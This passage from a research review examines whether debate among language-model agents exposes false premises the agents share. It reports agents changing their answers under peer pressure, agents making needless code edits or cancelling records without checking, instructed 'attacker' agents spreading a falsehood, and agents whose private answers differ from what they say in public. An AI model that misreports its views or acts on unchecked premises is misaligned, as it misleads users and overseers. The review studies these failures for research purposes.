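Ignorance is still a large part of the problem when the questions come from ordinary people. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five small models on 500 sound questions from CREPE and 500 with false presuppositions. The score was the probability that a method would rate a random false-premise question as more suspect than a random sound one, so guessing would score 0.5. When asked directly whether the premises were sound, four models scored between 0.64 and 0.67 and the fifth scored 0.43. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states scored between 0.69 and 0.78. The models therefore had some information that their answers didn't reveal, but even their internal states separated the two kinds of question only moderately well. Results on exam facts may not carry over to everyday questions, because a textbook error is often easier to identify than an everyday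 misunderstanding.

### Agents that could have checked

Agents can often test a premise before they act on it. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that were already fixed. The agents could have discovered this by running the code, but they made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. *Failure as a Process* (2026) traces 30.7% of the decisive errors in coding agents' work to a false premise, more than to any other trigger. In one case, an agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which means the sudo program is missing, and concluded that it lacked permission to continue.

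A small change to the instructions can make a model check a premise. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. Claude Code's choices followed the existing code 7.5% of the time, and Codex CLI's did 0.8% of the time. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised these rates to 94.4% and 88.3%, and both agents then reported the conflicts in every run. Without that sentence, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those.

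Zhao and colleagues varied how much evidence an agent sees in 16 tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, which presupposes that there is only one. When the search displayed one reservation but gave a total of two, 36 older agents went ahead in 54% of runs. When it displayed both, they went ahead in 20%. Most of the agents could state the total correctly when asked separately, yet most of those still went ahead in at least a quarter of their runs.

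The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did much better. When the search showed a total of two matches, they always opened the second reservation and never cancelled either one. But when the search returned the first match with no sign of another, they cancelled it in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any agent. If nothing the agent can read distinguishes a case with one matching record from a case with two, it is equally likely to act in both before asking the user a question. Adding more debaters who see the same search result would not change this.

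### Accommodation

People also let unstated premises pass, usually for good reason. If a colleague says, "I have to collect my sister from the station", you accept that the colleague has a sister, even if you had never heard of her. Linguists call this accommodation, which *Let's CONFER* (2025) defines as a listener adjusting their background knowledge to accept a presupposed fact as true. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described presuppositions as part of the common ground, the beliefs that speakers take each other to share. David Lewis, as quoted by Zhao and colleagues, added that a missing presupposition enters the conversation "provided that nobody objects".

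Accommodation saves time when speakers are usually right, but it lets a mistake into the common ground without discussion. Researchers have used the idea to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs, and Zhao and colleagues extend it to agents, where a tool's result can serve as the objection. Models may also do less than people to establish common ground. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a comparison in which models were 77.5% less likely than people to include the conversational steps that establish it.

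If accommodation is the explanation, a falsehood should go unchallenged more often when a speaker takes it for granted than when the speaker states it or asks about it. Davide and Collovà's 18 acceptances out of 25 fit this prediction. So does the folder experiment, in which the record showed one item. Agents acted in 67% of runs when the user only made the request, and in 28% when the user added the false claim that the record was empty. But an agent that deletes a folder containing one file may just be following instructions if nobody has said that the folder is empty. Zhao and colleagues also found the opposite effect with the reservation request, where agents acted in 65% of runs without the added claim "There is only one" and in 78% with it. They suggest that the older agents check claims about the record they are about to change, and trust claims about other records.

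*Pushback in a Haystack* found that models objected less to a false statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend. This fits the theory, since a sensible listener would more readily accommodate a premise from a reliable source, but it would also fit a general tendency to defer to authority.

Accommodation explains the yarn problem less well, because a listener can add one surprising fact to the common ground but can't accept two facts that contradict each other. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the contradiction, chose one of the figures and carried on. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for completing problems whose premises are correct, and Arena similarly suspects that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever they receive. A habit of finishing the task would explain both why models silently choose between contradictory figures and why they quietly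 accept presuppositions, while accommodation mainly explains the second.

### Objecting to sound premises

When Wagner instructed a model to check the premises of CREPE questions, it challenged sound and false premises alike, with 57% false challenges. This suggests that the tendency to accommodate false premises is not the whole problem. Using the model's internal states to decide when to give the instruction tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

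Across four sets of questions and several families of models, Wang and colleagues found that methods that caught more false presuppositions usually also rejected more true ones. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of the false presuppositions in questions about cancer, but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler factual questions, it accepted 76% of the true ones.

These results complicate measuring what a model knows by asking it directly. A model that calls every premise false will reject all the false ones without knowing anything about them. Li and colleagues required a correct explanation of the flaw, which partly guards against this. But every problem they gave with the instruction to check was flawed, so their results don't show how often the instruction would lead a model to find fault with a sound problem.

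Most real questions are sound. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13%. They therefore combined a method's average score on false-premise questions, V_F, with its average score on sound questions, V_T, as follows:

overall score = 0.13 × V_F + 0.87 × V_T

A method that gains one point on false-premise questions is worse overall if it loses more than 0.15 points on sound ones. By this measure, just answering the question beat every method designed to catch false presuppositions. But the measure gives equal weight to needless corrections and missed ones. If leaving a patient's false belief about cancer uncorrected is more than about seven times as harmful as questioning a true belief, a method is worth using even if it loses a point on sound questions for each point it gains on false-premise ones. Wang and colleagues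 also expect false presuppositions to be more common in fields such as medicine.

Needless objections are a problem even when the model eventually answers. Larson, in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, complains of models that keep asking whether a diagnosis is certain when the user wants to know what follows from it. Coding agents can also be too hesitant. When Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce a bug before changing anything, the agents made fewer unnecessary changes, but they also left partly fixed bugs as they were.

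A record of what it has tested, made before the challenge arrives, can help an agent avoid both mistakes. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), users wrongly complained about working code, and standard agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of the complaints. When agents first recorded which claims they had tested, the rate fell to between 23% and 50%, and they could still respond to valid bug reports. The newest models in Zhao's study were even more selective, cancelling the reservation in at least 96% of runs when only one matched and never when the search found two. In that test, however, the number of matches was enough to show that the premise was false.

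## Does debate expose a false premise that the debaters share?

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether debate exposes a false premise that the debaters share. Existing studies either state the false premise openly or count right answers without checking whether any model questioned a premise. A direct test would give every debater the same unstated false premise and count how often one of them challenges it. It would also count challenges from the same models working alone, since a model might have objected without a debate.

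Two cases from software security come close to this. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents look for security flaws and other agents try to refute what they find. Three agents working on wolfSSL, an encryption library, read the same specification and all adopted the same wrong byte order (the order in which a computer stores the bytes of a number). A more capable agent that started without the earlier context noticed the mistake. In the other case, the agents all dismissed a real flaw because triggering it seemed to take at least 174 MB of data. An agent with a different task then found a way to trigger it with 4.8 KB.

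In both cases, the agents agreed on a false premise until an agent with a different starting point overturned it. But these are only two anecdotes. The agent that caught the byte-order mistake also differed from the others in ability and instructions, so its starting point may not be why it caught the mistake.

### Five agents and a false claim presented as fact

*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a direct test of this question. Five copies of one model discuss a false claim that the prompt treats as settled, such as "Eating only lemons can cure all forms of cancer." After four turns, the program adds an authoritative correction, and the discussion continues for up to six more turns. Arman used 31 false claims and ran 310 discussions each with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

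The opening turns matter most here, because nobody outside the group has corrected the premise yet. Another model scored each group's stance from −3 (strong support for the false claim) to +3 (strong rejection). The Gemini groups stayed close to −3, so their members rarely questioned the claim. The GPT groups averaged close to zero, apparently because their individual turns clustered near either support or rejection.

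After the correction, only 43.9% of the GPT groups and 27.1% of the Gemini groups gave up the false claim. These figures depend on the judge. When Arman had a Gemini model re-judge 31 discussions from each set, the number of groups that gave up the claim fell from 16 to 11 for GPT and from 8 to 3 for Gemini.

The agents could also disagree with one another and still keep the false premise. In another version, the program sometimes told the agents that they were agreeing too quickly and that each must find a flaw in the consensus. This raised the recovery rate of the GPT groups to as much as 61.6% but did not raise that of the Gemini groups. Arman classified 85 Gemini responses to this instruction, all written after the correction, and found that 94% kept the false claim and explained it differently. In the lemon discussion, all the agents concluded that lemons cure cancer, but one credited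 alkalinity, another acidity and another autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their own parts. Among the GPT responses, 24% defended the false claim in this way and 49% conceded that it was wrong.

This experiment gave every agent the same false premise, but stated it openly. The prompts also invited the agents to elaborate on it, so a model may have played along with a claim that it would reject if asked. Without a comparison with single models, the results can't show whether discussion made the agents more or less critical. Still, a stated premise should be easier to challenge than a hidden one, which makes the Gemini result discouraging.

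### One, two or three misinformed agents

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) varied how many of three debaters received the same false information. Each misinformed debater got a short passage pointing to a wrong answer, with no hint that it might be unreliable. The others saw only the question. No debater was instructed to deceive.

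A debate can look robust to one misinformed agent just because the other two outvote it. Becker and colleagues therefore compared each debate with a majority vote among three agents, in which the same number had the passage as in the debate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about whether most people would consider an action ethical.

| Misinformed agents | Llama-3.3-70B, debate | Llama-3.3-70B, vote | GLM-4.7-Flash, debate | GLM-4.7-Flash, vote | GPT-OSS-120B, debate | GPT-OSS-120B, vote |
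|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 87.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| 1 | 80.7 | 87.7 | 77.8 | 85.1 | 73.1 | 84.8 |
| 2 | 56.1 | 35.1 | 59.6 | 38.6 | 52.6 | 38.6 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 44.2 | 20.2 | 43.0 | 30.1 |

When only one agent has the false passage, the others can dispute the premise, but debate does worse than the vote because it gives the misinformed agent a chance to persuade them, while the vote overrules it. The condition closest to a shared premise is the one where all three agents have the passage, so none starts from different facts. There, debate beat the vote in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of question. The exception was Llama-3.3 on fill-in-the-blank questions that require common sense.

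So debate can undo some of the damage from a falsehood that every participant has read. This is probably the best evidence in favour of debate on shared premises, but an agent can receive a passage without relying on it. With the false passage in its prompt, GLM-4.7-Flash still answered 23% of the ethical questions correctly on a single try. Some debates among three misinformed agents therefore probably began with one agent already giving the correct answer, and the debate may have spread that answer to the others.

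The exchange may not explain the whole result either, because debaters had several turns to reconsider and the passage appeared in a different part of their prompt. A fairer comparison would add the control that Batra and colleagues used, in which each model reconsiders alone.

Becker and colleagues also counted right answers, which an agent can reach without mentioning that the passage is false. The recovery was far from complete, as debates among three misinformed agents scored 16 to 45 percentage points below a single answer from a model that hadn't seen the passage. The researchers chose passages because they reliably misled models, so less convincing falsehoods would presumably do less harm.

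### What labellers find in failed debates

Another approach is to read debates that went wrong and look for the cause. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, tested three debate methods with nine models on 13 sets of questions. They then drew a random sample of 100 failed debates and sorted them by hand into four categories:

- Collective delusion, in which agents reinforce one another's incorrect assumptions, accounted for 65%.
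- Selection failure, in which a correct answer comes up but the final step for choosing an answer misses it, accounted for 17%.
- Incorrect conformity, in which an agent with the right answer gives in to a wrong consensus, and context degradation, in which the discussion deteriorates through repetition or a drifting format, made up the remaining 18% between them.

The 65% figure fits the idea that shared premises go unchallenged, but "incorrect assumptions" could include a misremembered date or a faulty multiplication as easily as a hidden premise. The category also doesn't distinguish agents that began with the same mistake from those that picked it up from one another. In the second bridge debate, C gives up its mistaken eight-tonne limit and adopts the others' assumption that the bridge is sound. If the bridge had rusted through, one reader might have labelled that debate collective delusion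 and another incorrect conformity. Li, Duan and colleagues don't report how often labellers agreed.

Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often debate exposes a false assumption. It also can't show that debate caused the errors, since three agents that start with the same wrong answer would also get it wrong by voting. On the same benchmark, the standard form of debate scored slightly higher on average than a vote among five answers for four of the five text models.

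*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies 456 transcripts in which agents failed to share, challenge or respond to one another's reasoning effectively. In 156 of them, agents accepted weak reasoning without enough scrutiny or failed to use strong evidence. In 98, the agents interpreted the task or question differently, so the failure came from premises they did not share. The labellers attributed only one transcript to sycophancy, where an agent defers to others instead of judging for itself.

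### How facts disappear from a discussion

To challenge a premise, a debater often needs a fact that counts against it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many such facts remain after a discussion. They used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 split the background of each into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if leaving it out could change how a reader interprets the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, and the agents then talked for three rounds.

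By the last round, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's response. The loss varied with the model, the material and which agents could read whose messages, and GPT-4.1 lost the most. When copies of GPT-4.1 discussed news stories and all read one another's responses, 67.8% of the critical facts disappeared, compared with 19.2% when they went through three rounds without interacting. Most of the loss in this test therefore came from the interaction.

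Suppose that in the first round of the bridge debate, C mentions that an inspector saw rust, and neither A nor B responds to this. If C then leaves the rust out of its later answers, all three models end the debate treating the bridge as sound, even though C could have challenged that premise at the start.

Wan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would give a misleading picture of the issue. When they included every fact that at least one agent still mentioned, the answer was yes for 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. When they included only the facts that all the agents still mentioned, the answer was yes for about 90% or more.

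In a further test, groups misjudged 19.2% of a set of clear-cut moral cases. The researchers had chosen these cases because a single model judged them correctly when given the full background, so discussion could only lower the score.

This evidence concerns facts rather than premises. Anyone who reads the whole transcript can still find a fact that is missing from the last round, and some omissions are harmless summarising. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5 roughly 77% of the time about which facts were critical, so the loss rates are approximate.

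Newer models can combine scattered facts well if every agent reports honestly. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), Yan, Yue and colleagues gave five agents partial views of an object being moved and asked where it ended up. They tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. Before the agents shared what they had seen, only about 7% of their votes were for the right place. After they talked, a majority chose the right place in 72.5% of runs.

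When one key witness lied, that figure fell to 14.2%. An agent that accepted the witness's story had to assume that the witness was honest, and that assumption is much like a shared hidden premise. About half of the groups that failed agreed on the false location, and the other half reached no conclusion. However, Yan and colleagues had the witness work against the group, whereas no agent deliberately promotes an ordinary mistake.

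### When one debater is right

Debaters are more likely to drop a false premise if one of them has evidence against it. Becker and colleagues gave some agents a true passage that supported the right answer. On common-sense questions, informing one agent produced 48% to 81% of the gain from informing all three, while misinforming one agent produced only 25% to 28% of the loss from misinforming all three. True information therefore had more influence than false information on those questions. The gap was smaller on factual questions, where GLM-4.7-Flash showed none.

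Logic puzzles give a debater an even better chance, because the puzzle contains everything needed to prove a point. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who can do either. Most teams had three models. Each model first worked out every character's role alone, and then the team discussed the characters one at a time.

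Debate raised the share of puzzles that teams solved completely from 17% to 69% when the puzzle had four characters, and from 3% to 36% when it had eight. A stronger model could break ties in the team's final answer, which may explain part of the gain, but the agents' individual answers also improved, from 35% to 77% with four characters.

Agents that began a round in a wrong majority usually failed to correct their answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished with the right answer 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini did so 30.0% of the time, and the rate for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was as low as 3.6%. Agents that began in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time. Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but of all the changes that Wu and colleagues tracked, they had the strongest link with a team's final accuracy.

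These percentages include cases in which two of the three agents agreed and the third argued for another answer. If all three share a false premise, none of them argues for another answer, and the rate of correction would presumably be lower. The puzzle format also has the agents discuss every character's role, so any wrong assumption about a role is bound to come up. In an ordinary debate, nothing ensures that the agents discuss their hidden premises.

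Good arguments did seem to help agents reach the right answer. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, rated the soundness of the agents' reasoning. Agents that followed highly rated reasoning, whether their own or a teammate's, answered correctly more than 90% of the time. For agents that didn't, the figure was mostly below 55%.

Debate may help more when a debater can demonstrate a mistake. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups from three small models and compared the accuracy of each group's vote before and after debate. After debate, six of the ten groups did better on grade-school mathematics, but all ten did worse on common-sense questions. One group combined GPT-4o-mini with two copies of the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Its score rose from 88.4% to 92.8% on mathematics and fell from 66.2% to 64.4% on common sense.

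One common-sense question is what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". A model that picks the right one has little evidence to show a peer that prefers the other, whereas it can point to the line that contains an arithmetic mistake. This difference doesn't explain every result, since four groups also got worse at mathematics. Wynn and colleagues found that models often abandoned a correct answer after reading a peer's faulty reasoning.

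*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares groups of models with groups of people on a task based on the psychologist Peter Wason's tests of deductive reasoning. Discussion improved the average member's answer more often than it preserved the best member's. The models followed majorities more than people did, made less use of information that only one member had, and settled on an answer earlier. The human groups gained more on average but lost their best member's initial answer more often.

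Dissenters in a debate are usually wrong. In debates among three different models on six sets of questions, *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) found that the minority had the right answer in about a quarter of split cases. To benefit from those cases, the other debaters have to assess the dissenter's argument rather than simply side with whoever disagrees.

Debaters may have little time to expose a false premise they share, because they can reach agreement quickly. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), panels of models judging proposed solutions were unanimous on only 25% of them before debate, and a single round of debate eliminated the disagreement. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents ended up unanimously wrong on 23.9% of the questions they had initially disagreed about.

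The researchers then replaced one judge's vote with the result of an automatic check. Before debate, this changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 trials, each time correcting a mistake. After one, two or three rounds of debate, it changed none, since one correct vote could not change the result once the other judges agreed. The check rarely mattered even before debate, though, as the eight corrections involved only two solutions.

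## Do the arguments the models write show the premises they rely on?

When a debate ends in agreement, the transcript shows what the agreement relies on only if the arguments the models wrote match whatever led them to their answers. To check whether they match, researchers have read models' internal states, questioned agents in private, compared the reasons given by agents that agree, and interrupted agents before they could write any reasons.

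### A premise that survives a change of answer

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested whether an agent that gives in to a majority still represents the premise behind its original answer. They used two-step questions, such as one that asks for the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a church in Barcelona. To reach "Madrid", a model must first work out that the church is in Spain. If the model writes only "Madrid", that premise is hidden.

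The experiment had four steps:

1. The agent answers alone. Ni and Zou continued only if it was right.
2. Scripted peers, three in the main test, all give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". They mention neither Spain nor Italy.
3. A moderator asks the agent to answer again, with its own first answer still in view.
4. Just before the agent writes its second answer, the researchers look for traces of "Spain" in its internal activations.

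Ni and Zou first tried to detect the agent's preferred answer directly, using multiple-choice questions. To test that method, they had a coordinator order the agent to report a particular letter regardless of its own answer, so they knew that the reported answer and the agent's own answer differed. The method ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so they looked for the link instead.

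### How researchers read an unspoken word

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, the activations. A final operation turns the last layer's activations into a score for every word or part of a word (a token) that could come next. An older method, the logit lens, applies that final operation to an earlier layer, which assumes that all layers encode information in the same way. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced, corrects for the differences between layers:

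lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the activations at one layer. J is a table of numbers that records how a small change at that layer alters the last layer, averaged over many texts. The remaining terms are the model's usual final operation, in which norm rescales the result, W converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are those the activations tend to make the model write, immediately or later.

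Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the method with the company's model, Claude. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8, and the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers although nobody had written the word. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, which shows that the unwritten word had helped produce the answer.

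A J-lens reading measures a model's tendency to write a word, not its belief. The basic version also misses concepts that take more than one token. According to a mathematical analysis in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the reading mainly reflects a few concepts that the model may express soon. Ni and Zou therefore say that an agent represents a premise, not that it believes it.

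### What agents represent after giving in

Ni and Zou counted how often the original link was among the top 100 tokens, out of at least 128,000, in layers they had chosen beforehand. They subtracted the same figure for a control, the link from an unrelated question. If "Spain" reached the top 100 in 50% of readings and the control did so in 5%, the score would be 0.45. The table gives the score for agents that had switched to the majority's answer. In the second version, the researchers replaced the agent's first answer with "(answer submitted)".

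| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Score for original link | Gave in, own answer hidden | Score for original link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When the agent could see its own earlier answer, three of the four models still represented the link to that answer while abandoning it. The logit lens scored 0.06 or less on the same layers. But an agent that can see its earlier "Madrid" might work back from it to "Spain", so Ni and Zou ran a second version with the earlier answer hidden. All four models scored clearly above the control in that version, so an agent can work out the link from the question alone while giving the majority's answer.

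A low score does not show that an agent has dropped its premise. When a coordinator ordered every agent to give the wrong answer regardless of what it believed, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.25 and the other models scored 0.04 or less. The same models scored between 0.48 and 0.79 when they answered alone. An agent can follow an order without changing its mind, so a low score can have other causes. We therefore can't use the scores to work out what share of the agents privately disagreed.

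The results also depend on the generous cut-off of the top 100 tokens. With the top 10, the score with the answer visible falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models. The test covers only facts that a model knew, which were 3% to 9% of those available. Hardly any agents gave in on capital-city questions like the Madrid example, so most of the evidence comes from questions such as which country contains the city where a person was born.

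In the second bridge debate, C took over the majority's premise along with its answer, but it is unclear whether other agents that gave in did the same. They represented the link behind their peers' answer more than agents that had only heard that answer mentioned. This may be mere association, however, because an answer such as "France" fits many birth cities. "Rome" does imply Italy, but Ni and Zou found no clear sign that the 14 agents that gave in on capital-city questions represented their peers' link. Agents that agree on an answer may therefore rely on different premises.

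In another version, the peers stated their false premise, saying that the Sagrada Familia is in Italy and that Italy's capital is Rome. Agents gave in at least as often as before (in 8% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 49% to 97% for the others), so stating the false premise did not make them more likely to reject it in this test. When the peers correctly named Spain but said its capital was Rome, agents gave in 0% to 24% of the time. This comparison is rough, because the mistake about Spain's capital is probably easier to catch.

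### Whether the surviving premise affects the answer

Ni and Zou then tried something like Anthropic's spider test. They added the pattern for the original link to the activations of agents that had given in, and checked whether the original answer became the most likely one. In Qwen3.5-4B, it did in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they added a control link and 6% with a random pattern. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19%, 9% and 5%. Adding the link had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the original answer worked in all four models.

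This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the readings. Ni and Zou picked the most effective strength after seeing the results, and for the larger Qwen model the gap between the original link and the control could be due to chance. The failure in Gemma is also hard to interpret, since adding one pattern at one position may not match how the model uses the link.

The peers in all these tests followed a script. In a free debate between three copies of one model, only Llama had enough agents that knew the relevant facts but switched to a peer's wrong answer for analysis to be possible. Those 29 agents still represented their original link, with a score of 0.20. But reading the agents' internal states was not a better way to choose the group's answer. After the first round, a vote based on internal readings was right in 69% to 79% of cases, and a vote on the stated answers was right in 71%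 to 81%.

### Accepting a falsehood without saying so

An agent's private answer can also be worse than its public statements. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, with up to three of them instructed to keep asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked every ordinary agent the question in a separate call that the others couldn't see. They did this with six models.

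With three attackers, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In one discussion about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, an agent called Grace privately answered Orchies, though the correct answer is Amsterdam. Publicly, Grace only remarked on how many agents had come across Amsterdam and asked why the sources differed, so a reader would probably have thought Grace was undecided.

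The private question asked agents to draw on the discussion, so they might have been reporting the group's view. But when Huang and colleagues asked for the agents' own view instead, 86.4% of the false answers stayed false. Part of the gap between private and public answers may come from the format, since no agent had to state an answer in the discussion. The model that labelled the public messages may also have missed indirect endorsements. Agents that still had the right answer rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns.

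Huang and colleagues contrast this with studies such as *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), in which agents agreed publicly but kept or returned to their own view in private. Agents can be more or less persuaded than they sound, so a reader can't correct for the mismatch by assuming they are always less persuaded.

### The same answer for different reasons

Even when agents mean what they write, they may agree on an answer but disagree about why it is right. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) illustrates this with three agents that recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One says that it stimulates the heart's beta-1 receptors, another that it blocks muscarinic receptors, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. Only the second is right, so the other two agents support a correct answer with a false premise. A tally of answers would show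 perfect agreement, but anyone who read the transcript could see the conflict.

Wang and Yang measured such conflicts automatically. For each question, they took the agents that chose the majority answer, split each agent's response into steps, and compared the steps of every pair of agents. One program estimated the probability that two steps contradict each other. Another turned each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how closely the two lists point in the same direction, a measure called cosine similarity. The score for two steps r and s combines the two:

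- align(r, s) = −1 if the probability of contradiction is above 0.7
- align(r, s) = cosine similarity of r and s otherwise

Wang and Yang matched each step with the step in the other response that gave the highest score. They averaged these scores in both directions, then across pairs of agents, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. They also reported the similarity alone and the contradiction rate, the share of matched pairs whose steps contradict each other.

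Three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B debated 500 questions from MedQA, which have four options each, and 499 from MedThink-Bench, which have between three and ten. Each debate lasted a single round.

| Measure | MedQA, before debate | MedQA, after | MedThink-Bench, before | MedThink-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rate | 10.4% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| Similarity | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
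| Combined alignment | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.881 |

Contradictions became rarer, but the agents' reasoning also became slightly less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. In their account, agents delete conflicting statements without replacing them with shared reasons. Accuracy was nearly the same as in a vote without debate.

There are reasons to be cautious about both changes. After debate, about 15% of the MedQA questions and 14% of the MedThink-Bench questions had no majority answer, so the measures exclude them. These questions were probably harder. If they all counted as fully contradictory, the contradiction rate after debate would be higher than in a vote without debate. The drop in combined alignment doesn't depend on the excluded questions, but on MedQA it is too small to distinguish from no change.

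The prompts also differed. The first asked agents to "think step by step", while the second only asked them to use the other responses and give an answer. Some of the change may come from agents writing out less of their reasoning. In a sample of 100 MedThink-Bench questions, 5% of the agreeing responses after debate contained no reasoning steps. MedThink-Bench also includes reasoning steps written by experts, and the share of these that appeared in at least one agent's response fell from 87.4% to 80.2%.

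The alignment score is a fairly crude measure. Pairs of agents that chose different answers still scored between 0.83 and 0.95, because they used similar medical language. Three medically trained people rated 50 pairs of agreeing responses, and their ratings were only weakly related to the alignment score. Even the third of pairs with the lowest alignment scores received an average rating of 4 out of 5, which meant that the agents shared the same core reasoning.

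### When different reasons are a strength

Wang and Yang grouped the 50 least aligned cases with correct answers from each of MedQA and MedThink-Bench. In the largest group, with 23 MedQA cases and 18 MedThink-Bench cases, agents gave different reasons that didn't contradict each other. Agents cited contradictory facts in only two MedQA cases and one MedThink-Bench case. Wang and Yang class different but compatible reasons as a severe failure, but such reasons can make an answer more credible.

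Suppose one model writes that a bridge will hold because 10-tonne lorries crossed it last year, and another writes that it will hold because its design allows for 15 tonnes. If the lorries were in fact empty, the second argument is unaffected. If both models had cited the lorries, they would have given only one argument.

However, both arguments also assume that the bridge has not weakened since. If it has rusted through, both fail, even though they share no stated premise. A third model that cites this morning's inspection does not need that assumption. The value of different reasons therefore depends on whether their hidden premises differ too, and a measure that compares only the written steps can't detect this.

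In *Disagreement as Data* (2026), agents sorting utterances into categories sometimes chose the same label for different reasons, and sometimes chose different labels after very similar reasoning.

### Answers that come before their arguments

An agent's written argument may also have had little effect on its decision. Batra and colleagues tested this with 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety and refusal. Three copies of one open model answered alone and then debated for three rounds. As a control, each copy also reconsidered its answer alone.

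Batra and colleagues examined the responses in which an agent changed its answer, excluding questions with numerical answers. They removed everything the agent had written in that round and made the model choose an option immediately. If its choice matched the answer it had eventually given, that answer could already be obtained before the agent wrote that round's reasoning.

| Model | Changes already readable, debate | Changes already readable, reconsidering alone |
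|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In debate, about half to two thirds of the changes were predictable once the agent had read its peers' messages. In those cases, the agent's argument seems to elaborate on a decision it had already made. The other changes became predictable only as the agent wrote, so its reasoning may well have affected them.

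Part of the gap between the two conditions probably arises because an agent in a debate can switch to an answer it has just read, while an agent working alone has to find a new one itself. The influence would still come from reading what the peers wrote.

Batra and colleagues used Qwen to test whether the delay before the answer mattered. When they replaced the agent's reasoning with neutral filler, the gap remained, at 62.9% against 15.6% for the control. When they replaced it with reasoning about an unrelated question, the gap nearly closed, at 52.6% against 48.0%. They conclude that not all reasoning-like text preserves the effect. But most of the narrowing came from a rise in the control, which is harder to explain.

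Arguments still have some influence. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen either the peers' final answers or the peers' reasoning, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect on its preference, though the two are hard to separate completely because the reasoning often gives away the answer. A good argument in a peer's message may persuade an agent, which then writes a different argument of its own. A reader who wants to learn why the agent changed its answer would do better to start with the messages it had just received than with the argument it wrote.

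Labels on the messages also affect an agent's preference. When the researchers presented a peer's response as the agent's own earlier opinion, without changing a word, the agent's preference moved strongly towards it. Moving the same text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. The effect of labels may help explain why Qwen3.5-4B gave in much more often in Ni and Zou's test when it couldn't see its first answer, although Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden.

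### Needed premises and used premises

Ennis distinguishes the assumptions an argument needs from those the arguer used. A transcript is enough to establish the needed ones, even if the model settled on its answer before it wrote the argument. For example, an argument that a bridge is safe because lorries crossed it last year needs the assumption that the bridge has not weakened since. If it has, the argument fails, however the model reached its answer.

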